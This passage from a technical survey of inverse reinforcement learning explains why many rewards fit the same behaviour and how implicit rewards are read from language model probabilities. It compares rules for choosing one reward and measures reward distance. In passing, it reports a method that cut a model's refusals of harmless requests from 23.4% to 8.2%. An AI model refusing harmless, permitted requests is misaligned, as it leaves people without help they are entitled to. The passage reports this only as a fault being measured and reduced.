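Here c_i is the cost that constraint i limits, ξ_i is any nonnegative number, and a constraint is active if the agent is exactly at its limit. Inactive constraints have no effect on the set. The result requires that some policy keep every cost strictly below its limit.

They also show that the theorem depends on using entropy to measure randomness. Other measures can make a unique policy optimal without giving every action positive probability. In the same example without the safety rule, suppose that instead of adding entropy to its expected reward, the agent subtracts half the sum of its squared action probabilities. It then always chooses B if B's reward is at least 1 higher than A's, so the observer again learns only an inequality between the rewards.

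Entropy avoids this because its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. Giving an unused action a small enough probability therefore adds more weighted entropy than it reduces reward, however bad the action is. If the measure of randomness has a finite slope at zero, the agent may never take bad actions, and we then can't tell from its behaviour how bad they are.

### Continuous states and actions

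The theorem covers finitely many states and actions, which excludes continuous quantities such as a robot's position or a steering angle. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend the result to very general sets of states and actions for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Probability densities replace probabilities, and the reward may change from step to step. Two bounded rewards produce the same soft-optimal densities if and only if they differ by potential shaping, where the function v may also change from step to step and must be zero after the last step.

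If the observer sees only what the agent does, the rewards can also differ on any set of states and actions that the agent has zero probability of encountering. In a continuous space, each individual point is such a set, so the reward at any one point can take any value. These sets are the same for all rewards, because all soft-optimal policies in a given environment assign zero probability to the same events.

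Cao and colleagues work out a continuous case close to the question Kalman asked in 1964. The state and the action are each a single number, the next state is a linear function of both plus Gaussian noise, and the reward is a quadratic function of the state and action. The soft-optimal action follows a normal distribution with a fixed variance and a mean linear in the state. Three numbers describe this policy (the slope and intercept of the mean, and the variance), but a quadratic reward has six coefficients, so three degrees of freedom remain even with perfect knowledge of the policy and the system. One of these is the constant added to the reward.

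## Reading a reward from a language model's probabilities

A language model is a random policy. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and writes an answer by drawing one token after another. It computes these probabilities by applying a softmax to scores called logits, so none of them is zero. The maximum-entropy theorem therefore applies, and every language model is soft-optimal for some reward. Most work on language models uses a variant of the theorem in which closeness to a second model replaces entropy.

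### Closeness to a reference model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers start with a model that imitates text and tune it to give answers with a high reward. The reward usually comes from a separate model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. To stop the tuned model from drifting too far, developers subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model, called the reference model π_ref. For a prompt x, they look for the answer probabilities q(y) that maximise

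Σ q(y) · r(x,y) − β · Σ q(y) · log( q(y)/π_ref(y|x) ), summed over answers y.

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the reference model, and β > 0 is its weight. If the reference model gives all k answers the same probability, the penalty is β·log k minus β times the entropy of q. The entropy objective is therefore a special case, with β in place of λ.

Take any model π that gives every answer positive probability, and let

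r(x,y) = β · log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + c(x),

where c(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt. As with entropy, π is the only best choice under this reward, and no other reward fits. For any reward r, the best probabilities are π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), divided by their sum Z(x), and taking logarithms gives the formula again with c(x) = β·log Z(x).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced this way of reading a reward from a language model in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They solved the known expression for the best probabilities for the reward and used the result to train models. In the Bradley–Terry model of human choices, the probability that people prefer one answer to another is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the first answer's reward minus the second's. The term c(x) cancels in d, so developers can fit the language model's probabilities directly to people's choices,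 without a separate reward model. The remaining term, β·log(π/π_ref), is called the model's implicit reward.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent rewards have the same best model and predict the same human choices between answers to one prompt, so those choices cannot distinguish them. They prove that every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form β·log(π/π_ref), provided the reference model gives every answer positive probability. There is only one because, if two such rewards differed by a function f(x) of the prompt x, one model's probabilities would be exp(f(x)/β) times the other's. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so f(x) must be zero.

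### An example with two answers

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the tuned model gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.1 · log(0.8/0.5) = 0.047 for A and 0.1 · log(0.2/0.5) = −0.092 for B. The difference is 0.1 · log 4 = 0.139. Rewards of 100.139 for A and 100 for B fit equally well, because the probabilities determine only the difference between the two rewards.

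Even the difference depends on β and on the reference model, neither of which is visible in the tuned model's answers:

| Reference probabilities of A and B | β | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.139 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1.386 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.081 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 0.139 means that people prefer A about 53% of the time, and a difference of 1.386 means 80% of the time. If the reference probabilities are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, B has the higher reward because tuning raised its probability from 0.1 to 0.2, even though the tuned model still gives A four times out of five.

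### Token by token

So far an entire answer has counted as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat each token as an action instead. The state s is the prompt and the text written so far, the action a is the next token, and the next state s' is the same text with that token added. Answers have a limited length, so discounting is unnecessary. The fitting rewards are

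r(s,a) = β · log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) + v(s) − v(s'),

where v can be any function of the text that is zero once the answer has ended. Over a whole answer, the v terms cancel except for v at the prompt, which is the c(x) of the earlier formula. The total reward of each answer is therefore fixed up to a constant for the prompt, but its division among the tokens is not.

For example, let answer A be "It rained." and answer B "It snowed.", with no other answers possible. The table gives three token rewards for the tuned model, with β = 0.1 and reference probabilities of 0.5:

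| Token | Reward on the verb | Reward on the full stop | Large reward on "It" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| "rained" | 0.047 | 0 | −4.953 |
| full stop after "rained" | 0 | 0.047 | 0 |
| "snowed" | −0.092 | 0 | −5.092 |
| full stop after "snowed" | 0 | −0.092 | 0 |

The rewards in each column add up to 0.047 for A and −0.092 for B, and the same model is optimal for all three columns. Putting the whole reward on the final token matches the usual practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward model scores only complete answers.

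Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also examined the individual terms β·log(π/π_ref). They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on people's choices between whole summaries of Reddit posts. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer, they then changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. The terms for the wrong tokens stood out, while the others changed little. This qualitative result, from a few examples, is compatible with the ambiguity. The two models determine each term, which equals r(s,a) + v(s') − v(s). The term measures how much a token changes the prospects of the answer, including everything still to come, and does not measure how much reward arrives at that token.

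### Rewards from logits

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to read a reward from a single model, without a reference model. It proves that the logits of a model trained to predict the next token are soft action values that solve a standard inverse reinforcement learning problem. Subtracting the soft value of the next state from a token's logit gives a reward, which the paper calls "endogenous".

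The logits give one choice of v, but that choice is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every logit after a given text raises the value of that text by 5 and moves reward between tokens, but leaves all probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that even full knowledge of the policy would not reveal the true reward. They avoid the problem by adding up the rewards over each answer and comparing only answers to the same prompt. The total is the logarithm of the answer's probability, times the entropy weight, plus a constant that cancels in the comparison.

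They tested these totals on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method picked the better answer 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four reward models trained for the purpose. It did much better than that reward model on chat (84.7% against 69.5%) and somewhat worse on mathematics (56.7% against 60.6%).

In a second experiment, Li, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The model was already soft-optimal for that reward, but training could still change it because the theory behind the experiment drops the entropy term when it defines the new policy. Without that term, maximising the logarithm of an answer's probability favours the most probable answers. The gain shows that the model's more probable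 answers were often better, and it does not require the model to have had a goal beyond its probabilities. They say a second round should bring no further gain, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward it implies.

Their theory also assumes that whoever wrote the training text was soft-optimal for the true reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists near-optimal demonstrations among the method's assumptions. That assumption is doubtful for web text. If a misconception is as common there as the correct statement, an accurate next-token predictor gives both the same probability and therefore the same reward. Li, Xu and colleagues warn that training on the endogenous reward could amplify a model's biases.

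### Rewards from an earlier version of the model

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) starts from models fine-tuned on 100,000 example answers. Its token reward is log π − log π_ref, where π is the fine-tuned model and π_ref is a copy saved halfway through the fine-tuning. The paper sets v, which is otherwise free, to zero and chooses the reference that works best in further training.

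Training on this reward improved four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred their answers to those of the fine-tuned models in 55% to 67% of comparisons on three benchmarks. Keeping the value terms, which amounts to potential shaping, lowered the win rates by 2 to 9 percentage points. Equivalent rewards share an optimum, but a training run with noisy estimates and limited time may get closer to it with some of them than with others.

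The choice of reference mattered more. Without a reference, the win rates fell to between 40% and 51%. The reward is then a sum of log-probabilities, which are never positive, so every additional token lowers the total and training favours short answers. Very early and very late checkpoints also worked less well than the halfway one. These results support using the halfway checkpoint for training, but they give no reason to think that the model was optimising the reward relative to that checkpoint rather than to some other one.

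### Rewards from sampled answers

An observer who cannot see the probabilities can still estimate the implicit reward from samples. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network to score one answer from a tuned model above several answers, four by default, from the model before tuning. The best possible scores are log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. The reward's scale is also undetermined, because the network learns the reward divided by β.

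To check the method, Beigi and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B on five known reward models and compared the recovered rewards with the originals. The rank correlations, which ignore scale, were between 0.81 and 0.89. Both rewards ranked the same answer higher in 84% to 88% of answer pairs. They then trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 rated the new models' answers above those of the originally tuned models in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

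Beigi and colleagues accepted that several rewards can produce the same policy and aimed only for one that explains the change from the old model to the new. They also split the recovered reward into interpretable features and penalised those linked to known faults, which reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. They needed a labelled set of roughly 100 to 500 bad answers to find the faulty features, so the reward alone did not show which of its parts were unwanted.

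### Whether the model wants the reward

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues point out that any language model's logits are optimal soft action values for some token reward. The proof uses only the probabilities, so it also covers an untrained network with random weights and a table of word-pair frequencies with a small probability added for unseen pairs, neither of which has ever received a reward. The existence of an implicit reward therefore does not show that a language model aims to maximize it.

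*LC-ERD* (2026) goes further, concluding from the same identity that pre-training builds a reward describing the logical consistency of the data. But the identity guarantees that a reward exists even for a model trained on contradictory text, so its existence is not evidence that it tracks consistency. That evidence would have to come from the actual values of the model's probabilities.

If we swap the two models in the formula, so that the tuned model is the reference, the original model is optimal for the negative of the implicit reward. In the example, this negated reward is 0.139 higher for B than for A, although the original model gives both the same probability and no one trained it to favour either. The formula also gives the same implicit reward to a model tuned on a reward and a model fine-tuned on texts in which A appears 80% of the time, if both give A a probability of 0.8.

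The sign of the implicit reward is equally unhelpful, because a negative value means only that an answer is less likely under the trained model than under the reference model. The average over the reference model's answers is negative whenever the two models differ, and is −0.022 in the example. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues use this to explain why the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected answers can fall during training while the gap between them grows.

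The reward can also change with the instructions. Li, Xu and colleagues tested one model under system prompts for different fields, using pairs of answers written for academic readers. The endogenous reward ranked the preferred answer higher 77% of the time with the academic prompt, but only 32% of the time with the prompt for literature and art. An observer can define a single reward by including the prompt in the state, but that reward ranks many of the same pairs in opposite orders under different prompts.

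The reading has more support when the observer knows how the model was made. Beigi and colleagues studied models that had been tuned by reinforcement learning on a known reward, starting from a known reference model, and the recovered reward resembled the training reward. Even there, the success of models retrained on the recovered reward is weak evidence about wanting, because direct preference optimization on the tuned model's answers, which fits no separate reward, reproduced its behaviour slightly better, with a win rate of 49.6% against 48.1%.

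## Choosing one reward from the many that fit

All fitting rewards explain the behaviour equally well, so an observer who needs a single reward has to add a rule for choosing it. One such rule is to set the free function v to zero, as the work on language models did. The observer could instead look for the widest gap between the observed actions and their alternatives, find the most random policy that agrees with the record, or average over many rewards.

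### The largest margin

Ng and Russell, who derived the condition for state-only rewards in 2000, proposed choosing the reward that makes the observed actions better than their alternatives by the widest margin. Their linear programme maximises

Σ [ Q^π(s,π(s)) − max Q^π(s,a) ] − c · Σ |R(s)|,

where both sums run over states and the maximum is over the actions that π does not take. The reward must make π optimal, and no |R(s)| may exceed a fixed limit. Without the limit, multiplying the reward by ten would make the margin ten times as wide. The weight c ≥ 0 favours small rewards and sets many of them to exactly zero.

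For "switch in Left, stay in Right" and a limit of 1, the sum of the margins is 1.8 · (R(Right) − R(Left)). The programme therefore returns 1 for Right and −1 for Left if c is below 1.8, and 0 for both if c is above 1.8.

The same programme also works for rewards on states and actions, where c has more influence:

| Weight c | Stay in Left | Switch in Left | Stay in Right | Switch in Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
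| Below 0.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.8 to 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 to 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Above 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's behaviour gives the observer no basis for choosing c. The rule also treats the alternatives as about as bad as the limit and c allow, so it assigns the same reward to an agent that barely prefers Right as to one that strongly prefers it.

### Matching feature counts

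In a large environment, observers usually restrict the reward to a weighted sum of k known features, w·φ(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + … + w_kφ_k(s,a). A feature might record whether a car is in the middle lane or has just hit another car. The expected discounted feature counts of a policy are

F(π) = E[ φ(s₀,a₀) + γ·φ(s₁,a₁) + γ²·φ(s₂,a₂) + … ],

and the policy's expected return is w·F(π).

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this to imitate an expert without knowing the weights. If a policy's counts are within a distance ε of the expert's, its return is within ε of the expert's for every w whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats three steps:

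1. It finds the weights, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
2. If this margin is at most ε, it stops.
3. Otherwise it computes an optimal policy for these weights and adds it to the list.

Some mixture of the listed policies then has counts within ε of the expert's. An agent carries out the mixture by drawing one policy at the start of each run and following it throughout. The number of expert runs needed grows slightly faster than the number of features. For two features, γ = 0.9, an error of 1 and 95% confidence, the guarantee requires about 1,750 runs.

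Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm need not recover the expert's reward. In the two-room world, the arbitrary first policy can determine which reward it returns. Suppose the expert starts in each room with equal probability and follows "switch in Left, stay in Right", and each of the four room-action pairs has its own feature. If the algorithm starts from "stay in both rooms", its first weights are proportional to −5 for staying in Left, 0.5 for switching in Left, 4.5 for staying in Right and 0 for switching in Right. If it starts from "switch in both rooms", they are proportional to 0, −4.5, 9.5 and −5, in the same order. Both sets of weights make the expert's policy the only optimal one, so the algorithm stops after one round with a perfect imitation. But switching in Left has a positive reward in the first run and a negative one in the second.

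The guarantee also depends on the features. If the only features are the two rooms, "stay in both rooms" and "switch in both rooms" have the same counts, 5 and 5. An imitator could therefore match the counts of an agent that never moves by moving at every step. The two policies have equal returns under any reward that depends only on the room, but not if the agent also cares about moving. Abbeel and Ng show that the imitator's shortfall is at most proportional to the largest error in fitting the reward with the features.

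### The most random policy with the observed counts

*A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) criticises the largest-margin approach for biasing the learned reward. It instead uses a rule that Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008 and extended in 2010 to environments with random transitions. Among all policies that match the observed feature counts F_obs, the rule chooses the one with the highest discounted entropy H(π), with the aim of assuming nothing about the agent beyond those counts.

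Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the reward from this choice. A standard way to maximise something under a constraint is to add the constraint to the objective, multiplied by unknown numbers called Lagrange multipliers:

H(π) + w·( F(π) − F_obs ).

Since w·F(π) is the expected return under the reward w·φ(s,a), the best policy for any given w is the soft-optimal policy for that reward, with λ = 1. The multipliers are therefore reward weights. Call this policy π_w and its value function V_w. The maximum of the expression above is then

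D(w) = E[V_w(s₀)] − w·F_obs,

and the right multipliers are those that minimise D.

To find the slope of D, differentiate the soft Bellman equation with respect to one weight w_i. The derivative of a smoothed maximum is an average weighted by the softmax probabilities, so

∂V_w(s)/∂w_i = Σ π_w(a|s) · [ φ_i(s,a) + γ·E[∂V_w(s')/∂w_i] ], summed over actions a.

This is the ordinary recursion for the value of π_w when the reward is feature i alone. The derivative of E[V_w(s₀)] is therefore the predicted count F_i(π_w), and the derivative of D is the predicted count minus the observed one. Each step of the algorithm moves the weights in the opposite direction, with step size α:

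w_i ← w_i + α · ( F_obs,i − F_i(π_w) ).

If the agent spends more time in Right than the current reward predicts, the algorithm raises the reward for Right. It stops changing the weights when all predicted counts match the observed counts. D is a maximum of functions linear in w, so it is convex and the algorithm cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global.

Gleave and Toyer also show that −D(w) is the expected log-probability of the agent's actions under π_w, with later steps discounted. The rule is therefore equivalent to choosing the reward that makes the behaviour most probable. Choosing by probability also allows rewards that are not linear in the features. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Wulfmeier and colleagues used the difference in counts as the error signal for training a neural network. Gleave and Toyer note that such rewards lose the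 original maximum-entropy justification but seem to work well in practice.

The version from 2008 applies the principle to whole paths. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses the 2008 formula, in which a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The two versions agree in a deterministic environment. If transitions are random and an observer multiplies the formula by the transition probabilities, the resulting model treats the agent as if it could choose the random outcomes. Suppose one action gives a reward of 5 for certain, and another gives 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. Since 0.01 · exp(10) is larger than exp(5), this model predicts that the agent gambles about 60% of the time. A soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 gambles less than 1% of the time.

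### When the weights exist

A minimising w exists if the observed counts lie strictly inside the set of attainable counts. For every direction in which w could grow, some policy then has counts further in that direction than F_obs. The term w·(F(π) − F_obs) for that policy grows in proportion to the length of w, and entropy is never negative, so D(w) eventually rises in every direction and has its minimum at finite weights. If some features are redundant, the attainable set is flat. The observed counts must then lie strictly inside that flat set, and several weights give the same minimum.

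The argument fails when the counts lie on the boundary, and *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) shows that the counts of an ordinary optimal policy lie there, with the reward weights pointing straight outwards. No policy has counts further in that direction, so the algorithm can keep increasing the weights. For "switch in Left, stay in Right" and a single feature for being in Right, a weight of 5 gives each observed action a probability of 0.989, and a weight of 10 gives 0.9999. The weight the observer reports then depends on when the algorithm stops, or on an added penalty for large weights.

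The choice of features affects the result even when the weights exist. The random policy from earlier switches with probability 0.8 in Left and stays with probability 0.9 in Right. If it starts in each room with equal probability, its discounted count for Right is 8.46. With a feature only for Right, the algorithm returns a reward of 2.26. The fitted policy has the same count, but it chooses the action that leads to Right with probability 0.885 from both rooms, instead of 0.8 from Left and 0.9 from Right.

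With a separate feature for each room-action pair, the fitted policy is exactly right, but the weights are no longer unique because potential shaping changes them without changing the policy, so the result depends on the starting weights. From a given starting room, every policy earns the same total from a shaping term, which means that updates based on the difference between observed and predicted counts never move the weights in a shaping direction. An algorithm that starts with all weights at zero therefore returns the reward with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit.

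### Bayesian priors

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, gives every reward a probability. The observer chooses a prior P(r) and multiplies it by the probability of the observed actions:

P(r | record) ∝ P(r) · Π [ exp(Q⋆(s,a)/β) / Σ exp(Q⋆(s,b)/β) ].

The product runs over the observed steps and the inner sum over the actions b. Q⋆ is the action value of an ordinary optimal policy under r, and a larger β > 0 means the agent makes more mistakes.

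If two rewards give the observed actions the same probability, Bayes' rule multiplies their prior probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change, however long the record becomes. For example, suppose an agent that never makes mistakes follows "switch in Left, stay in Right", and the prior is uniform over state-only rewards between −1 and 1. After observing the policy, the posterior mean reward is −1/3 for Left and 1/3 for Right. With a uniform prior between 0 and 1, the means are 1/3 and 2/3.

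Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that a uniform prior over rewards also makes some policies more likely than others. The two-room world showed the same effect with normally distributed rewards, where "stay in both rooms" was optimal only about 2% of the time. Lazzati and Metelli regard this as a bias that an uninformed observer should remove. That is debatable, since treating all policies as equally likely is also an assumption about the agent.

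The method takes a lot of computation because it has to solve for a new optimal policy for each reward it tests. Gleave and Toyer say that it has worked only in relatively simple environments, such as small discrete ones.

### The average of the fitting rewards

Lazzati and Metelli replace the uniform prior by one that limits the size of the value function and the penalties, and scales these limits so that each policy gets an equal share. They then take the average, or centroid, of the rewards that fit the observed policy. Up to a positive factor and an added constant, the centroids are:

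- for an optimal agent, 1 for the observed action and 0 for any other, in the states it visits
- for a soft-optimal agent, log π(a|s)
- for the Bayesian behaviour model, log π(a|s) minus the logarithm of the largest action probability in that state.

The first two follow from the formulas for all fitting rewards. The limits on v are symmetric around zero, so v averages to zero and the shaping term disappears. Each unobserved action's penalty ranges from zero to the same limit, so all the penalties have the same average. This leaves the reward for the observed action in one case and the myopic reward in the other, both of which only restate the policy.

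Lazzati and Metelli's simulations support this. In 10-by-10 grids with five actions, they reversed the direction of the four movement actions and then planned with these rewards. The resulting policies mostly chose the expert's original actions.

One visit to each state is enough to estimate the centroid for an optimal agent. If the agent starts in each room with equal probability, eight runs suffice for 95% confidence. For the soft-optimal agent in the example, the guarantee requires over half a million runs to bring every reward within 0.1. This bound is very loose, since the usual standard error for the logarithm of a probability of 0.1 falls to 0.1 after only 900 visits.

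### Normalisation by classification and regression

Economists choose one reward by fixing an anchor action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* allows the observer to fix any weighted average of the rewards in each state,

Σ m(a|s) · r(s,a) = h(s), summed over actions a,

where the weights m add up to 1 in each state. It first trains a classifier to predict the agent's actions, which gives an estimate of log π. It then solves

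Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − h(s) + γ · E[ Σ m(a'|s') · Q(s',a') ]

by repeated regression. This is an ordinary equation for the value of a known policy m, with no maximum in it. Subtracting the m-weighted average of Q in each state and adding h(s) gives the only fitting reward that meets the constraint.

The paper compares the method with DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns mainly from steps on which the agent takes the anchor action. Each result is an average over 100 simulations:

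| Runs observed | Share of steps with the anchor action | Mean squared error, DeepPQR | Mean squared error, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while the new method's stayed below 0.5. The anchor action's reward was zero in these simulations, as the constraint assumes. The errors measure how well each method estimates a reward when the constraint is correct, so they can't be used to detect a false constraint.

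A further experiment replaced the anchor convention with data. The observer also had records of the outcomes other agents received in each state, which gave the average reward h(s) but not the agents' actions. With 5,000 such records, the method's error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 when it used the anchor.

### The fewest changes over time

In a task with a fixed number of steps, an observer can also allow the reward to change from step to step, which makes even more rewards fit. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank*, choose a fitting reward that changes as few times as possible, so their choice is stationary if any stationary reward fits.

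Shehab and colleagues' algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. It finds the longest final stretch that a single reward can explain, by checking whether a set of linear equations has a solution, and then starts a new stretch before it. They prove that the algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds the smallest possible number of reward changes. The reward is still not unique, because the algorithm takes any solution within each stretch.

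They tested it on a 5-by-5 grid with 50 steps and a true reward that changed five times. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes in each of ten trials. With estimated policies it needed a great deal of data:

| Runs observed | Average number of changes found |
|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 |

With less data, more rewards fit, including simpler ones. An observer with 200,000 runs would report a nearly stationary reward because the evidence for the other changes would be too weak.

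A second rule from the same paper is to choose rewards built from as few features as possible, without knowing the features in advance. Shehab and colleagues arrange the rewards in a matrix with one column per step and look for the lowest rank, meaning the fewest columns from which all the others can be built. Since this is hard to compute, they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values instead. In a simulation with two true features, a reward for being at home and one for being at water, the method recovered both. Here too the answer isn't unique, because the same rewards can be built from other pairs of features.

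### How fast the estimates converge

Earlier guarantees for maximum-entropy fitting bounded the error in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observed runs. In 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a rate of 1/n for rewards linear in a set of features. The rate applies to the squared error in the feature weights and to the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the divergence between the agent's runs and the fitted policy's runs minus the divergence that would remain with the best available weights. Reducing the excess divergence tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many runs, instead of a hundred times as many.

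If the environment is deterministic and the reward class contains a correct reward, the expected divergence is approximately d/(2n) for d features and a large number of runs n. With four features and 200 runs, this is 0.01. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, in this case, no method can improve on the rate for the weights by more than a logarithmic factor. If transitions are random, matching feature counts and maximising the probability of the recorded actions can give different answers for a finite record. Matching feature counts is still a convex problem, but maximising the probability of the actions generally isn't. No one yet knows whether any efficient algorithm achieves the best possible accuracy in random environments.

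The error in the weights counts for less in directions that have little effect on behaviour. It does not count at all in directions that have no effect, such as potential shaping in the discounted two-room world, so more runs do not reduce the uncertainty in those directions.

### Different rewards for the same behaviour

For the behaviour "switch in Left, stay in Right", the largest-margin rule with c = 0.5 returns a reward of 1 for staying in Right and −1 for everything else. Under this reward, the agent dislikes switching in Left and does it only to reach Right. The centroid rule returns 1 for both observed actions and 0 for the other two, so switching in Left is as rewarding as staying in Right.

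The two rewards also rank other policies differently. Starting from Left, "stay in both rooms" and "switch in both rooms" both earn −10 under the largest-margin reward. Under the centroid, the first earns 0 and the second earns 5.26.

For the random policy, with λ = 1, four of the rules give these rewards:

| Rule | Stay in Left | Switch in Left | Stay in Right | Switch in Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
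| Maximum-entropy fitting from zero weights | −0.60 | −0.16 | 1.01 | −0.25 |
| Centroid | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| Average reward of zero in each room | −0.56 | 0.56 | 0.97 | −0.97 |
| Reward of zero for staying | 0 | 14.92 | 0 | −15.73 |

All four rewards reproduce the policy exactly and, like any rewards that fit a random policy, rank all policies in this environment the same way. But they differ in which action has the highest reward, which has the lowest, and whether switching in Left is rewarded or penalised. A longer record of behaviour could not distinguish them, because they all predict the same behaviour. The choice among them depends on the selection rule, so anyone who reports one as the agent's own reward needs evidence for that rule as well as for the fit.

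## Using the fitted reward in a changed environment

An observer who has inferred a reward usually wants to use it, for example to train a machine or predict what the agent will do next. Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity as harmless if every fitting reward leads to the same result in the intended use. Rewards fitted to a soft-optimal agent meet this standard if the behaviour model is right and the environment stays the same. If the discount factor or the transition probabilities change even slightly, these rewards may lead to different results.

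### When the environment stays the same

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies in an environment the same way exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and changes that preserve the average reward of every action. Rewards that fit the same soft-optimal policy always meet this condition, so whichever one the observer picks ranks all policies in that environment as the true reward does, and has the same optimal policies. The same holds for rewards fitted with the behaviour model from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

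An ordinary optimal policy shows at most which policies are optimal, not how the rest rank. Skalse and Abate use a counting argument to show that rewards that fit the same behaviour can give different rankings in every environment except one with a single state and two actions. The two-room world, for example, has nine possible sets of optimal policies but infinitely many possible rankings. An observer who trains a machine on the fitted reward and gets an imperfect policy therefore can't tell how bad that policy is.

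### Changing the discount factor

The earlier example had two rewards, one with v = 0 and one with v(Right) = 5, that both fit an agent that switches in Left with probability 0.8 and stays in Right with probability 0.9. Suppose the agent stops caring about the future, so that γ falls from 0.9 to 0. Its choices now depend only on the immediate rewards and on entropy:

| Reward | Switch in Left, γ = 0.9 | Stay in Right, γ = 0.9 | Switch in Left, γ = 0 | Stay in Right, γ = 0 |
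|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| v(Right) = 5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.043 | 0.091 |

With v = 0, the fitted reward is the myopic reward, which only restates the policy, so the policy doesn't change when the environment does. This doesn't show that v = 0 is correct, because an observer who chooses it has in effect assumed that the agent never adapts.

The other reward gives a different policy because its shaping terms no longer cancel when the discount factor changes. With v(Left) = 0 and v(Right) = X, shaping subtracts 0.9·X from the reward for any action that leads to Right and adds X to the reward at the next step. At γ = 0.9, the added X is discounted to 0.9·X, which cancels the subtraction. At a new discount factor γ', it is worth only γ'·X, so every step that ends in Right has a net loss of (0.9 − γ')·X.

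The loss is small if γ' is close to 0.9 and X is moderate, but the observed behaviour puts no limit on X. If γ falls only from 0.9 to 0.89, the policies are:

| v(Right) | Loss for each step that ends in Right | Switch in Left | Stay in Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.791 | 0.895 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.560 | 0.741 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

All four rewards fit the original behaviour perfectly. With v(Right) = −1,000, the loss becomes a gain and the agent almost always chooses the action that leads to Right.

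### A distance between rewards

To turn such examples into a general result, Skalse and Abate need to measure how much two rewards disagree. Comparing the numbers directly would be misleading. Doubling a reward changes every number and no ranking, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for being in Right are almost equal and rank all policies in opposite orders. Their measure, called STARC (for "standardised reward comparison"), has three steps:

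1. Among all rewards that differ from the given one by shaping or by changes that leave every action's average reward the same, take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide it by the square root of that sum, so that the scale no longer matters. A reward of zero stays zero.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1, the maximum, if they rank them in opposite orders. It also bounds the loss from using the wrong reward. Suppose an observer replaces one policy with another that the fitted reward ranks at least as high. The regret is the return lost under the true reward, divided by the gap in true return between the best and worst policies. Skalse and Abate prove that, in a given environment, the largest possible regret lies between two positive constant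 multiples of the distance.

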